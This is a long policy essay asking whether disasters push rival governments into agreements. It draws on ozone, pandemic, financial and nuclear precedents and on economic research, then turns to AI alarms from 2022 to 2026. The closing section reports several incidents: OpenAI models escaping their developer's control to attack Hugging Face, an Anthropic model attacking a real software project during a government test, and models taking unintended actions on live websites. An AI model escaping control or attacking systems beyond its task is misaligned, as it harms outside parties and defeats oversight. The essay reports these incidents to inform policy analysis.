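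Governments began working to protect the ozone layer long before anyone reported the ozone hole. The UN Environment Programme adopted a plan for research and monitoring in 1977, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*. Work on a treaty started in 1981, although many countries doubted the science, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*. This led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed countries to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that the lack of limits disappointed many people. But the conference also authorised the UN to open talks on binding limits, with 1987 as the target. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

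Negotiations on limits opened in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive (2024). They produced the Montreal Protocol, which may be the most successful environmental agreement ever made. Almost every account gives the ozone hole some of the credit, and IISD's history says it spurred countries on.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the Montreal Protocol "was not a response to harmful developments or events" (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). During the talks, most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that didn't fit their models and might have had a natural cause. Clear proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988, six months after the negotiations ended.

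Both accounts could be right, since the hole may have alarmed voters and politicians even while the negotiators avoided relying on it. But a treaty process with a deadline was in place before news of the hole broke, so the hole can't have started that process.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that cooperation should have been difficult, because nobody knew at what chlorine level the danger began. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than three times that with no visible effect on ozone. Ozone began to collapse once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. American and Japanese satellites had flown over the growing hole for years, but their software rejected such low ozone readings as errors.

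Countries cooperated anyway partly because acting cost little compared with the harm. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same. For Americans, at least, this was close to the harmony game, in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do. The National Security Archive's documents show that White House economists helped persuade a divided cabinet, and that President Reagan wrote guidance for the talks by hand.

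Other governments had to be persuaded. The European Community opposed controls, and Benedick's team once came across official European negotiating instructions on the letterhead of a French chemical company. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The Option Space argues that industry resistance collapsed because DuPont, the American chemical giant, already had profitable substitutes. This probably overstates how ready the substitutes were, since Benedick recalls European, Japanese and Soviet officials insisting throughout the talks that alternatives didn't exist or cost too much.

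The evidence of 1988 had its largest effect on a treaty that countries had already signed. The Montreal Protocol at first covered eight chemicals. It allowed for regular scientific reviews and tighter limits, which governments used to extend the treaty to more than 90 chemicals and phase most of them out. In 1990 they agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries comply. The world has since eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. If a weak agreement is easy to strengthen, governments can therefore use a later shock to tighten it. AI companies and governments could copy this by agreeing now on modest limits and on who will review the evidence.

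### SARS, Ebola and Covid-19

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. China was slow to report it, but health authorities contained the outbreak within about four months of the first international alert. Two years later the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the binding International Health Regulations, extending the reporting requirement from cholera, plague and yellow fever to any outbreak that might become an international emergency. Governments had been discussing a revision since 1995, so, as after Chernobyl, they were finishing something they had already started.

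The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. Critics blamed the WHO for declaring an emergency very late. The organisation set up a new emergency programme, and experts again called for better coordination between countries, but no new binding agreement followed.

Covid-19 killed millions of people across nearly every country, so it should have been the strongest warning. According to the WHO, its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the organisation declared an emergency. The agreement gives nobody the power to punish a country that breaks it. The United States withdrew from the negotiations and then, in January 2026, from the WHO.

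As of December 2026, the Pandemic Agreement doesn't bind anyone, because countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, they would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Member states missed their first deadline of May 2026 and are now aiming for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

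Progress has been slow even on basic matters. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a round of talks in September ended without consensus on issues including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. Delegates told Ramakrishnan's organisation, the advocacy group Third World Network, that the mood was calm and they saw no reason to rush. That same month, one of the agreement's architects warned about the consequences of further delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

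Covid was the worst of the epidemics but produced the slowest agreement. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues argue that it wasn't a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and it built up over weeks, affected every place at once, and went on for years. Their analysis of the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* found that Covid dominated attention in the United States, but they saw little sign that politicians had drawn lessons for the next outbreak. The study stops in 2020, so it can't show what people learned later.

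The disagreement over where the virus came from also hurt cooperation. The United States and China have blamed each other, while nobody could dispute where Chernobyl's fallout had come from. The pathogen annex is about who gets scarce vaccines, which is a harder question than whether to warn neighbouring countries. Scientists cooperated much better than governments. They shared genetic data within days and developed vaccines in under a year, but rich countries then bought up most of the early supply.

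If AI does harm gradually, through many incidents with disputed causes, Covid may be a better guide than Chernobyl to how governments would react.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Chatham House cites two precedents, Chernobyl and the response to the 2008 crash. The 2008 response is one of the few cases in which the United States and China quickly joined the same effort. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, held their first summit. In April 2009 they promised $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy and set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for new risks.

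Governments and central banks could respond quickly to the 2008 financial crisis because they already had institutions that earlier crises had led them to create. Finance ministers founded the G20 in 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia. Central banks set up the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, after a German bank failed in 1974.

In December 2010 the Basel Committee published Basel III, a set of rules meant to help banks survive losses. The core rules concern equity, the money shareholders stand to lose before anyone else does. Under the old standard, a bank's equity had to equal at least 2% of its assets, weighted by risk. Basel III raised this minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%.

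Basel III isn't a treaty, and the Basel Committee can't enforce it. Each country promises to write the standards into its own law. Most of the large economies did so, which made the rules binding on their banks although no country had a legal duty to the others. Countries could adopt AI standards in the same way, without waiting for the US Senate to ratify a treaty, but any of them could later drop the standards on its own.

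The post-2008 banking rules began to weaken within a decade. In 2018 the US Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion, failed in March 2023, and a Federal Reserve review attributed the failure partly to weaker supervision. Regulators agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017 and planned to start it in 2022, but Britain delayed it until 2027. American regulators proposed their version in 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and said in 2024 that they would roughly halve the proposed increase in capital requirements.

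The G20 response did better on participation than almost any other case here, but less well at lasting once the fear faded. The reforms also left countries free to compete. Each country was expected to make its banks safer, which was in its own interest, without having to give up banking.

### Treaties without a disaster, and a danger without an adequate treaty

Some agreements came before anything went wrong. In December 1959, 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty that keeps military bases and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica. It lets members inspect one another's stations, although the American and Soviet governments could not agree on inspections for nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which like the Antarctic treaty still holds, bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids countries from claiming territory on the Moon.

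The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty count against Chesterman's claim that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, but they don't refute it. Fear of nuclear war lay behind both, and the Outer Space Treaty also followed a small accident in 1962, when an American nuclear test high above the Pacific damaged several satellites. More importantly, the great powers gave up little, because they had no bases worth fighting over in Antarctica and no practical use for a bomb in orbit.

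Chesterman describes a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge identified in 1980. A technology is easy to regulate before anyone knows its risks, but by the time the risks are clearer, regulating it is expensive. The Antarctic and space treaties were made at the early stage. It may already be getting too late to do the same for frontier AI, because companies have invested enormous sums and both leading countries think they have something to win. The Option Space also doubts that AI could follow these precedents, citing competition, security fears and political division.

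Climate change is the opposite case: the danger is well established, and countries have still not done enough. The climate talks had nearly everything the ozone talks had. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for the final round in Montreal, Benedick recommended an international scientific body on climate, and governments set one up the next year. They adopted a framework treaty in 1992, binding targets for rich countries in 1997 and, in 2015, the Paris Agreement, which requires countries to set targets but not to meet them. Despite these agreements, the world emits well over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

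The slow pace of climate change can't be the whole explanation, because ozone loss was slow too. Fossil fuels are also harder to replace than CFCs, because replacing them means changing most of the economy rather than a few products made by a few companies. Climate disasters also make poor focusing events. Floods and heatwaves are sudden and harmful, but scientists can usually say only that warming made them more likely or more severe, and opponents of action can treat each one as bad weather.

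Few companies make AI, as was the case with CFCs, but businesses across much of the economy hope to rely on it, as they do on fossil fuels. Which similarity matters more may depend on what an agreement would limit. A cap on the most capable systems would directly affect only a handful of companies, while a cap on AI in general would affect nearly everyone.

### Five conditions, and an oil spill to test them

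The Option Space draws on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and the epidemics to propose five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to produce an international agreement:

- An established body has the expertise and standing to bring countries together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Political incentives favour cooperation.
- A solution is ready.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which the post doesn't use, is a good test. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. A UN agency for shipping already existed. The cause was plain, and so was a solution, giving tankers a second hull. But the oil harmed only the United States, and in the 1970s shipping countries had rejected American proposals for similar protection. Because the harm didn't cross borders and incentives were poorly aligned, the conditions suggest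 a domestic law and no treaty, as after Three Mile Island.

The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues note. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990 and required double hulls on tankers that visited American ports. Binding international rules also followed. Countries adopted a treaty on preparing for oil spills in November 1990, and the UN shipping agency adopted a double-hull requirement for new tankers in March 1992.

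Cross-border harm therefore wasn't necessary for a common standard. The United States was too big a customer for shipping companies to ignore, and once they had to build safer tankers for American ports, a common standard cost them less. The American law created political incentives that were missing on the day of the spill. A country with enough control over the AI market, or over the chips AI runs on, might be able to do something similar. But China is trying to become less dependent on American technology, and the same pressure might speed up that effort.

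The post also leaves out the response to the 2008 crash. The crash met all five conditions to some degree, and governments responded quickly and together but signed no treaty. One or two cases can't settle the matter, but these suggest that the conditions predict whether governments will act together better than they predict what legal form the result will take.

The list has other weaknesses. Half a dozen cases are far too few to show which of the five conditions matter, since the conditions can be present or absent in 32 combinations. "Political incentives favour cooperation" also nearly restates the outcome. The post calls its findings "a rough map of what might matter". According to the post, two of the conditions are plainly missing for AI. No body has both the technical expertise and the diplomatic standing that the IAEA had in 1986, and it would often be hard to say whether a model,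 its developer, its user or an attacker had caused an accident.

### The trouble with famous cases

The Option Space chose well-documented events often mentioned in discussions of AI governance and deliberately included a range of outcomes, which is better than picking only successes. But as with near misses, a list of famous disasters will make reform look more common than it is, because a disaster often becomes well known when it leads to change.

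Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of 100 disasters lead to a treaty. If writers remember eight of those ten but only four of the other 90, treaties will have followed two-thirds of the disasters they remember, but only a tenth of all the disasters.

Nuclear accidents are a real example. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England, and the fallout drifted over parts of Europe. Less than two weeks earlier, a tank of nuclear waste had exploded at a Soviet weapons plant in the Urals, and the Soviet Union kept the explosion secret for decades. No treaty on nuclear accidents followed either accident, although the IAEA had opened that summer. Including these two lowers the share of serious accidents that quickly led to binding agreements from one in three to one in five.

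The same is true outside the nuclear industry. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A treaty on preventing major industrial accidents followed nine years later, but only about 20 countries have ratified it, and hardly anyone cites it as a model for AI.

Even the term "focusing event" can hide this bias. Birkland points out that nobody knows how much an event focused attention until its effects appear, so a writer who studies only events that became famous for their effects has assumed the conclusion. In *After Disaster*, Birkland avoids much of this problem by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as whole classes of event.

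| Event | Main international response | Delay | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Expert reviews of plants, by invitation | 3 years | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaties on warnings and emergency aid | 5 months | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Action plan | 6 months | No |
| Ozone hole, reported 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months, or 13 years from the hypothesis | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations | 2 years | Yes |
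| Ebola, 2014 | New WHO emergency programme | 2 years | No |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years, and still unfinished | Not yet |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Basel III | 27 months | Only through national law |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Treaty on oil spills, then double hulls | 20 months, then 3 years | Yes |
| No disaster | Antarctic Treaty, 1959, and Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None | Yes |
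| Climate change | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 23 years from the first climate treaty | Partly, since countries need not meet their targets |

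## Statistical studies of whether crises bring reform

Economists can avoid the bias towards famous disasters by counting every crisis in a set of countries, whether or not reform followed. They have done this mostly for inflation, debt and bank failures, which happen often enough to study statistically. Their studies test the crisis hypothesis, which holds that governments adopt painful reforms only once conditions get bad enough.

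### Why groups put off a reform they all want

After the First World War, the main political parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that their governments had to cut large deficits. But the right wanted indirect taxes and the left wanted levies on wealth, so the deficits continued. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) explains such delays as a war of attrition. Whoever gives in first pays most of the bill, so each group waits in the hope that the other is suffering more and will give in first.

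Suppose two groups have to split a tax bill of 100. The first to give in pays 70 and the other pays 30, so outlasting the other side is worth 40. Until one gives in, inflation costs each group between 0 and 20 a month, with every amount equally likely, and each group knows only its own loss. A group should hold out as long as 40 times the other side's chance of giving in that month is more than the group's own monthly loss.

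The groups with the largest losses give in first, so the longer the contest lasts, the smaller each side thinks the other's losses are. After two months, each can infer that the other loses no more than 10 a month, and the chance that the other will give in has fallen to about 25% a month. A group that loses exactly 10 a month gives in at this point, because its expected gain from waiting another month (25% of 40) only equals its loss. A group that loses 5 a month would hold out for six months.

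The table shows what happens when these two groups face each other:

| | Monthly losses | Gain from outlasting the other side | Months until reform | Combined loss while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 10 and 5 | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| A crisis doubles everyone's losses | 20 and 10 | 40 | 1 | 30 |
| The first to give in pays 90 | 10 and 5 | 80 | 4 | 60 |
| Both changes together | 20 and 10 | 80 | 2 | 60 |

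Doubling the losses halves the delay, while a more unequal split lengthens it. If the groups had to share the bill equally, neither would have a reason to wait. They would also settle at once if each knew the other's losses, because the group losing more would know it was going to give in first.

The model helps explain why governments often end up adopting a plan they once rejected. The programme that ended French inflation in 1926 was much like one from 1924, and the Israeli government had previously rejected many parts of the programme that succeeded in July 1985. The plans had hardly changed, but one side could no longer tolerate further delay. In France, the burden then fell mainly on the working class.

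A crisis may even leave people better off if it brings reform sooner. Drazen and Grilli (1990) argue in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* that very high inflation can have this effect. In a bad enough crisis, each group loses so much that its share of the tax bill hardly matters by comparison.

But faster reform isn't enough to make a crisis worthwhile. In the example, the crisis hurts twice as much for half as long, so the groups lose 30 either way. Drazen and Grilli likewise find that protecting people from inflation, for instance by linking wages to prices, delays reform but leaves expected welfare unchanged. A crisis would be worthwhile only if the earlier agreement prevented more harm than the crisis caused, perhaps by sparing future taxpayers some of the debt. The government would also have to be neutral. In the 1993 version of their paper, Drazen and Grilli concede that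 a government could use inflation to force through a deal that favours its own supporters, which would make the benefit of a crisis questionable.

### Is the hypothesis circular?

Rodrik's *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996) objects that the crisis hypothesis is close to a tautology. Governments consider reform only when existing policies seem to be failing, and a crisis is an extreme failure, so reform following crisis is "no more surprising than smoke following fire." The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because when a country in trouble doesn't reform, supporters can say its crisis wasn't bad enough.

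The claim that an AI accident would force cooperation has the same weakness. If an accident kills a thousand people and governments do nothing, defenders of the claim can always say that it would have taken ten thousand deaths. The claim can be tested only if they say beforehand how bad the accident must be and how soon governments would respond.

Economists can avoid part of Rodrik's objection by testing whether countries in an extreme crisis later do better than countries in a moderate one. That outcome is not obvious, since the countries in the worst crises have the most to fix. Allan Drazen and William Easterly ran such tests in 2001, using data from more than 150 countries.

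### Which crises came before reform

According to Campos and Nugent's *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?*, Drazen and Easterly found support for the hypothesis in crises of extremely high inflation and in those with an extreme black-market premium, where foreign currency cost far more on the street than at the official rate. They found no such pattern for large budget deficits, large trade and payments deficits or shrinking economies.

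In *Financial Reform*, Abiad and Mody (2005) studied 35 economies from 1973 to 1996. They scored each economy every year on six kinds of government control over finance, such as limits on interest rates and state ownership of banks. The total ran from 0 for a fully controlled system to 18 for a fully free one, and a rise of three points or more in a year counted as a large reform. An economy's score stayed the same from one year to the next more than three-quarters of the time.

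The effect of a crisis depended on its kind. In a balance-of-payments crisis, when a country runs short of foreign currency, the chance of a large reform was 9.7% a year, compared with 3.1% at other times. In a banking crisis, the chance of a large reform was 2.6%, compared with 5.5% at other times, and the chance of a reversal rose from 2.3% to 9.5%. Recessions and inflation above 50% made both reforms and reversals more likely. The data contain only about 40 large reforms, so some of these differences depend on a few cases.

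Overall, shocks set liberalisation back almost as often as they advanced it. Abiad and Mody think countries made most of their progress by learning from their own first steps and from their neighbours. Countries with tight financial controls usually kept them, but those that had loosened them a little were much more likely to go further. The Montreal Protocol similarly grew from modest limits to a near-total phase-out.

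In a larger and more recent study, *Policies in Hard Times*, Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021) found no sign that crises help bring reform. They combined data on 70 countries and 306 crises between 1973 and 2006, including banking crises, high inflation and government defaults. They used seven indexes of how freely different markets operated to compare countries in the five years from the start of a crisis with other countries over the same period.

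None of the seven indexes clearly rose after a crisis, and three fell by between 6% and 9% of their average values. Countries became less open to foreign capital, tightened restrictions on payments for trade and took more control of their banks. In democracies, no index changed by a statistically significant amount, although five of the seven estimates were negative. In autocracies, four indexes fell, and by larger amounts. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that autocrats who fear losing power after a crisis try to please powerful business interests, while democracies reach deadlock because voters and parties are more divided.

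These data stop before the 2008 crash that led to Basel III. Saka (2018) found that euro countries, all of them democracies, began to reverse their financial liberalisation after the crash. The reversal continued only in the countries that later had debt crises.

The studies disagree less than they seem to. In Abiad and Mody's data, the crises most clearly linked to large financial reforms were shortages of foreign currency, which Gokmen and colleagues did not count as a separate kind of crisis. Drazen and Easterly's strongest results concern governments that dealt with the problem that was hurting them. In *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi also found that governments were more likely to reduce inflation and deficits in a crisis. There is much less evidence that a crisis in one area helps governments pass difficult reforms in another. After a cyberattack by AI agents,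 governments might therefore improve cybersecurity without limiting how capable the agents can become.

"Reform" in most of these studies also means freeing markets, whereas people who worry about AI usually want governments to restrict it. They could find the reversals encouraging, because governments often took more control after a crisis. But some of those controls closed economies to other countries, which is a bad sign for international cooperation.

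*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2017), a review of this research, finds that economists still don't fully understand how a crisis would bring about reform. They can't choose at random which countries have crises, so a country that has one may already differ from its neighbours in ways that affect reform. Some groups may even help cause a crisis. In the model in *Engineering Crises* (Saint-Paul, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2021), people who expect to gain from the way a government resolves a crisis vote for policies that make one more likely.

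### What a crisis does to politics

Political crises may matter more for reform than economic ones. Campos and Nugent, working with Cheng Hsiao, studied about 100 countries from 1960 to 2000. Economic crises had little effect on whether countries opened up trade or loosened labour laws, and when they did have an effect, they more often slowed reform. Political crises often led to freer trade but frequently held back changes to labour law. Campos and Nugent think a political crisis can break up the coalition blocking a reform.

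A change of government can also bring reform, with less disruption than a crisis. In Abiad and Mody's data, large reforms were much more common in a leader's first year in office, although some new leaders reversed earlier reforms. Policy changed slightly less than usual during periods of coups and martial law. Someone preparing an AI agreement might therefore do better to have it ready when a new president takes office than to wait for an accident.

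Financial crises can also make reform politically harder. In *Resolving Debt Overhang*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) found strong evidence across many countries that voters become more extreme and ruling coalitions weaker after a financial crisis. In the abstract, they call the evidence that these changes then block financial reform "less clear-cut". But Alesina and colleagues found that governments with large majorities and few constraints are the most likely to bring deficits and inflation under control. A financial crisis may therefore give a government a stronger reason to act while taking away the majority it needs to do so.

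In the war-of-attrition model, the two effects can cancel out. Alesina and Drazen treat a more unequal split of the bill as a sign of a more polarised country. If a crisis doubles everyone's losses but also raises the loser's share from 70 to 90, reform still takes two months, as in the last row of the table, and the groups lose twice as much while they wait.

In *Going to extremes* (2016), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch looked further back, at more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies since 1870. In the five years after a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 6% of the vote to about 8%. The far left gained less. Governments' majorities shrank, and more parties entered parliament. Most of these effects had disappeared after ten years, as Cohen-Setton notes in a summary for the think tank Bruegel.

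Funke and colleagues did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks that were not financial. Voters may react differently to a financial crisis because they see it as somebody's fault, and an AI disaster would probably be somebody's fault too. Far-right parties often blame minorities or foreigners after a financial crisis, and they might do the same after an AI disaster.

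### From one country to two rivals

Nearly all this evidence is about reform within a single country. Alesina and Drazen say their argument applies to any policy that creates clear winners and losers, as an AI slowdown would. The United States and China might both want a slowdown, but each hold out for terms that put more of the burden on the other.

If so, negotiators could shorten a war of attrition without a crisis by working out a fairer deal. In the example, cutting the loser's share from 90 to 70 brings reform forward as much as doubling everyone's losses does, and both groups suffer less.

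However, the comparison also fails because inflation hurts both groups every month, while AI companies attract customers and investors by racing. In the model, a group gives in because of the losses it expects, not those it has already suffered. An AI accident would therefore push rivals towards a settlement only if it convinced them that they would lose more by continuing than they had thought.

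Giving in also achieves less between states than within one. When one group in a country accepts higher taxes, the government can collect them and end the inflation for everybody, but a country that slowed its AI development alone would not end the race.

An agreement would also need political support in both countries. Abiad and Mody's figures for balance-of-payments crises show roughly how much harder that is than reform in one country. If a crisis raises each country's chance of a large reform in a given year from 3.1% to 9.7%, and the two decide independently, the chance that both reform that year rises from about 0.1% to 0.9%. Negotiators could improve these odds by making each country's promise conditional on the other's, but a crisis that led to reform in one country and a backlash in the other would not produce an agreement.

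Competition may also work against AI agreements, although it encouraged financial reform. Abiad and Mody found that countries came under pressure to liberalise when others in their region were ahead, partly because they were competing for the same foreign investment. If a country restricts AI, it may lose business to its neighbours, which gives them a reason not to adopt similar restrictions unless they depend on its market or its chips.

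## How companies and governments have responded to AI alarms since 2022

There have been too few AI shocks to study statistically, the way economists study inflation and bank failures. But since late 2022, several events have alarmed people who build or govern AI, and each is a small test of whether alarm makes rivals cooperate. The early alarms were about what AI might do some day, and in 2026 AI systems began to do some of it.

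### ChatGPT and the Bletchley declaration

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company stopped. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies continued to develop AI after signing.

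In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The United States and China both signed the declaration, but it wasn't binding and didn't limit the danger it described. The consensus didn't last. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to report their safety tests to the government. A month later the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration of a follow-up summit in Paris.

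One lasting result of the summit was Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which later ran some of the tests that caused alarm in 2026.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the models of the time were so weak that studying them could teach researchers about as much about controlling advanced AI as studying bacteria can teach a psychologist. Anthropic instead supported state laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law. These laws apply to the largest American rivals alike, but they mainly require disclosure, so a developer can comply and still go as fast as it likes.

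### A model that was too good at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from release. The model could find more than ten thousand weaknesses in networks that people had thought highly secure, according to Goldstein's Council on Foreign Relations article, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). The model's abilities caused the alarm before any disaster had occurred.

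For Amodei this was the stronger evidence he had been waiting for since January. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that the risks were now undeniable and called for binding regulation modelled on the agency that certifies American aircraft. Independent testers would check powerful models for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

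The government could block the release of a model that failed.

This is one of the clearer cases of an alarm changing someone's position, because Amodei named the alarm and had said beforehand what kind of evidence would change his mind. But the alarm changed only what one company asked for, and no other developer or government had to act.

The US government seems to have drawn a different lesson. By June, Goldstein notes, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The Commerce Department had also ordered the company to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models. Evidence that AI is dangerous can also show a government that AI is a good weapon, which it may then want to keep for itself. Stalin reacted to Hiroshima in much the same way. Amodei did credit the Trump administration with an executive order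 that slightly increased the government's role in overseeing AI.

Anthropic's report of 4 June called for a way to coordinate a global pause. It said that a real slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The report also said that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who carried on in secret could take the lead. Goldstein objects that the report's analysis never mentions China, without which no global pause is possible.

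### The July breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had already gone to the police, not knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. Observers called the incident the first real case of an AI system escaping its developer's control, though the immediate damage was limited.

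People began calling for regulation almost immediately after the Hugging Face attack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*). In late August, OpenAI revealed that unauthorised message boards were central to the attack, which it called a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). One of the independent investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *the hugging face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

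OpenAI's own response was the most costly. Besides pausing frontier training, it put off selling shares to the public until it could, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions". But by the end of September it was launching products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the breach. The attack therefore prompted a response that the internal warnings had not.

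The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to agree on than an actual slowdown. The signers couldn't commit their companies to either. The petition also may not have been a response to the breach.

Also in July, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute said no harm resulted and published its investigation in October (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). By then most of the autumn's diplomacy was over. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during its own tests and internal work (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a fast response to a specific fault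 and needed no rival's agreement, but it didn't slow the development of more capable models.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

- **Evaluators inside each company.** Outsiders would get the same kind of access as employees, check that the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
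- **Agreement among companies in democracies.** They would set common safety standards and limit the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Agreement with authoritarian governments**, as far as each side could verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei reported that by November it had begun working with such evaluators. This may matter, since rivals distrust each other's promises partly because they go unverified. The second and third steps depend on other people.

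According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei within hours. They gave up nothing by agreeing, so a company that only hoped the others would go first could have agreed just as quickly.

A few days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI developers sincerely believe their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent, a technology blogger, doubts Amodei's motives, arguing that Anthropic has always marketed itself by talking about existential risk and that slowing frontier AI development would protect its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is real but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf thinks the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself.

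Both critics have a point, but neither shows the proposal is wrong. A freeze does favour whoever is ahead. Like the richer players in Tavoni's successful groups, Anthropic could offset this advantage by accepting limits that burden it more than its rivals.

### A week at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly opened nine days later. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Finland and Norway also led a group of 22 countries that day in declaring that people must keep control of AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" the next day. Aguirre (2026) describes these events in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, published by the Future of Life Institute.

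On Tuesday Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Companies rarely ask for international oversight that their own government has just rejected.

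The panel's warning shows that the July breach influenced international debate. Although the incident was between American companies and hurt nobody, world leaders used it as a reason to demand action two months later. But the declaration by 22 countries can't restrain frontier AI companies unless the United States or China enforces it. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but asked how many people would have to get hurt before governments acted. He wanted countries to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on recursive self-improvement.

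### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after rejecting international oversight, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu describes the accord as the US government's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

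The accord drew in more of the industry than the petition had, since xAI signed it, but no Chinese company did. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

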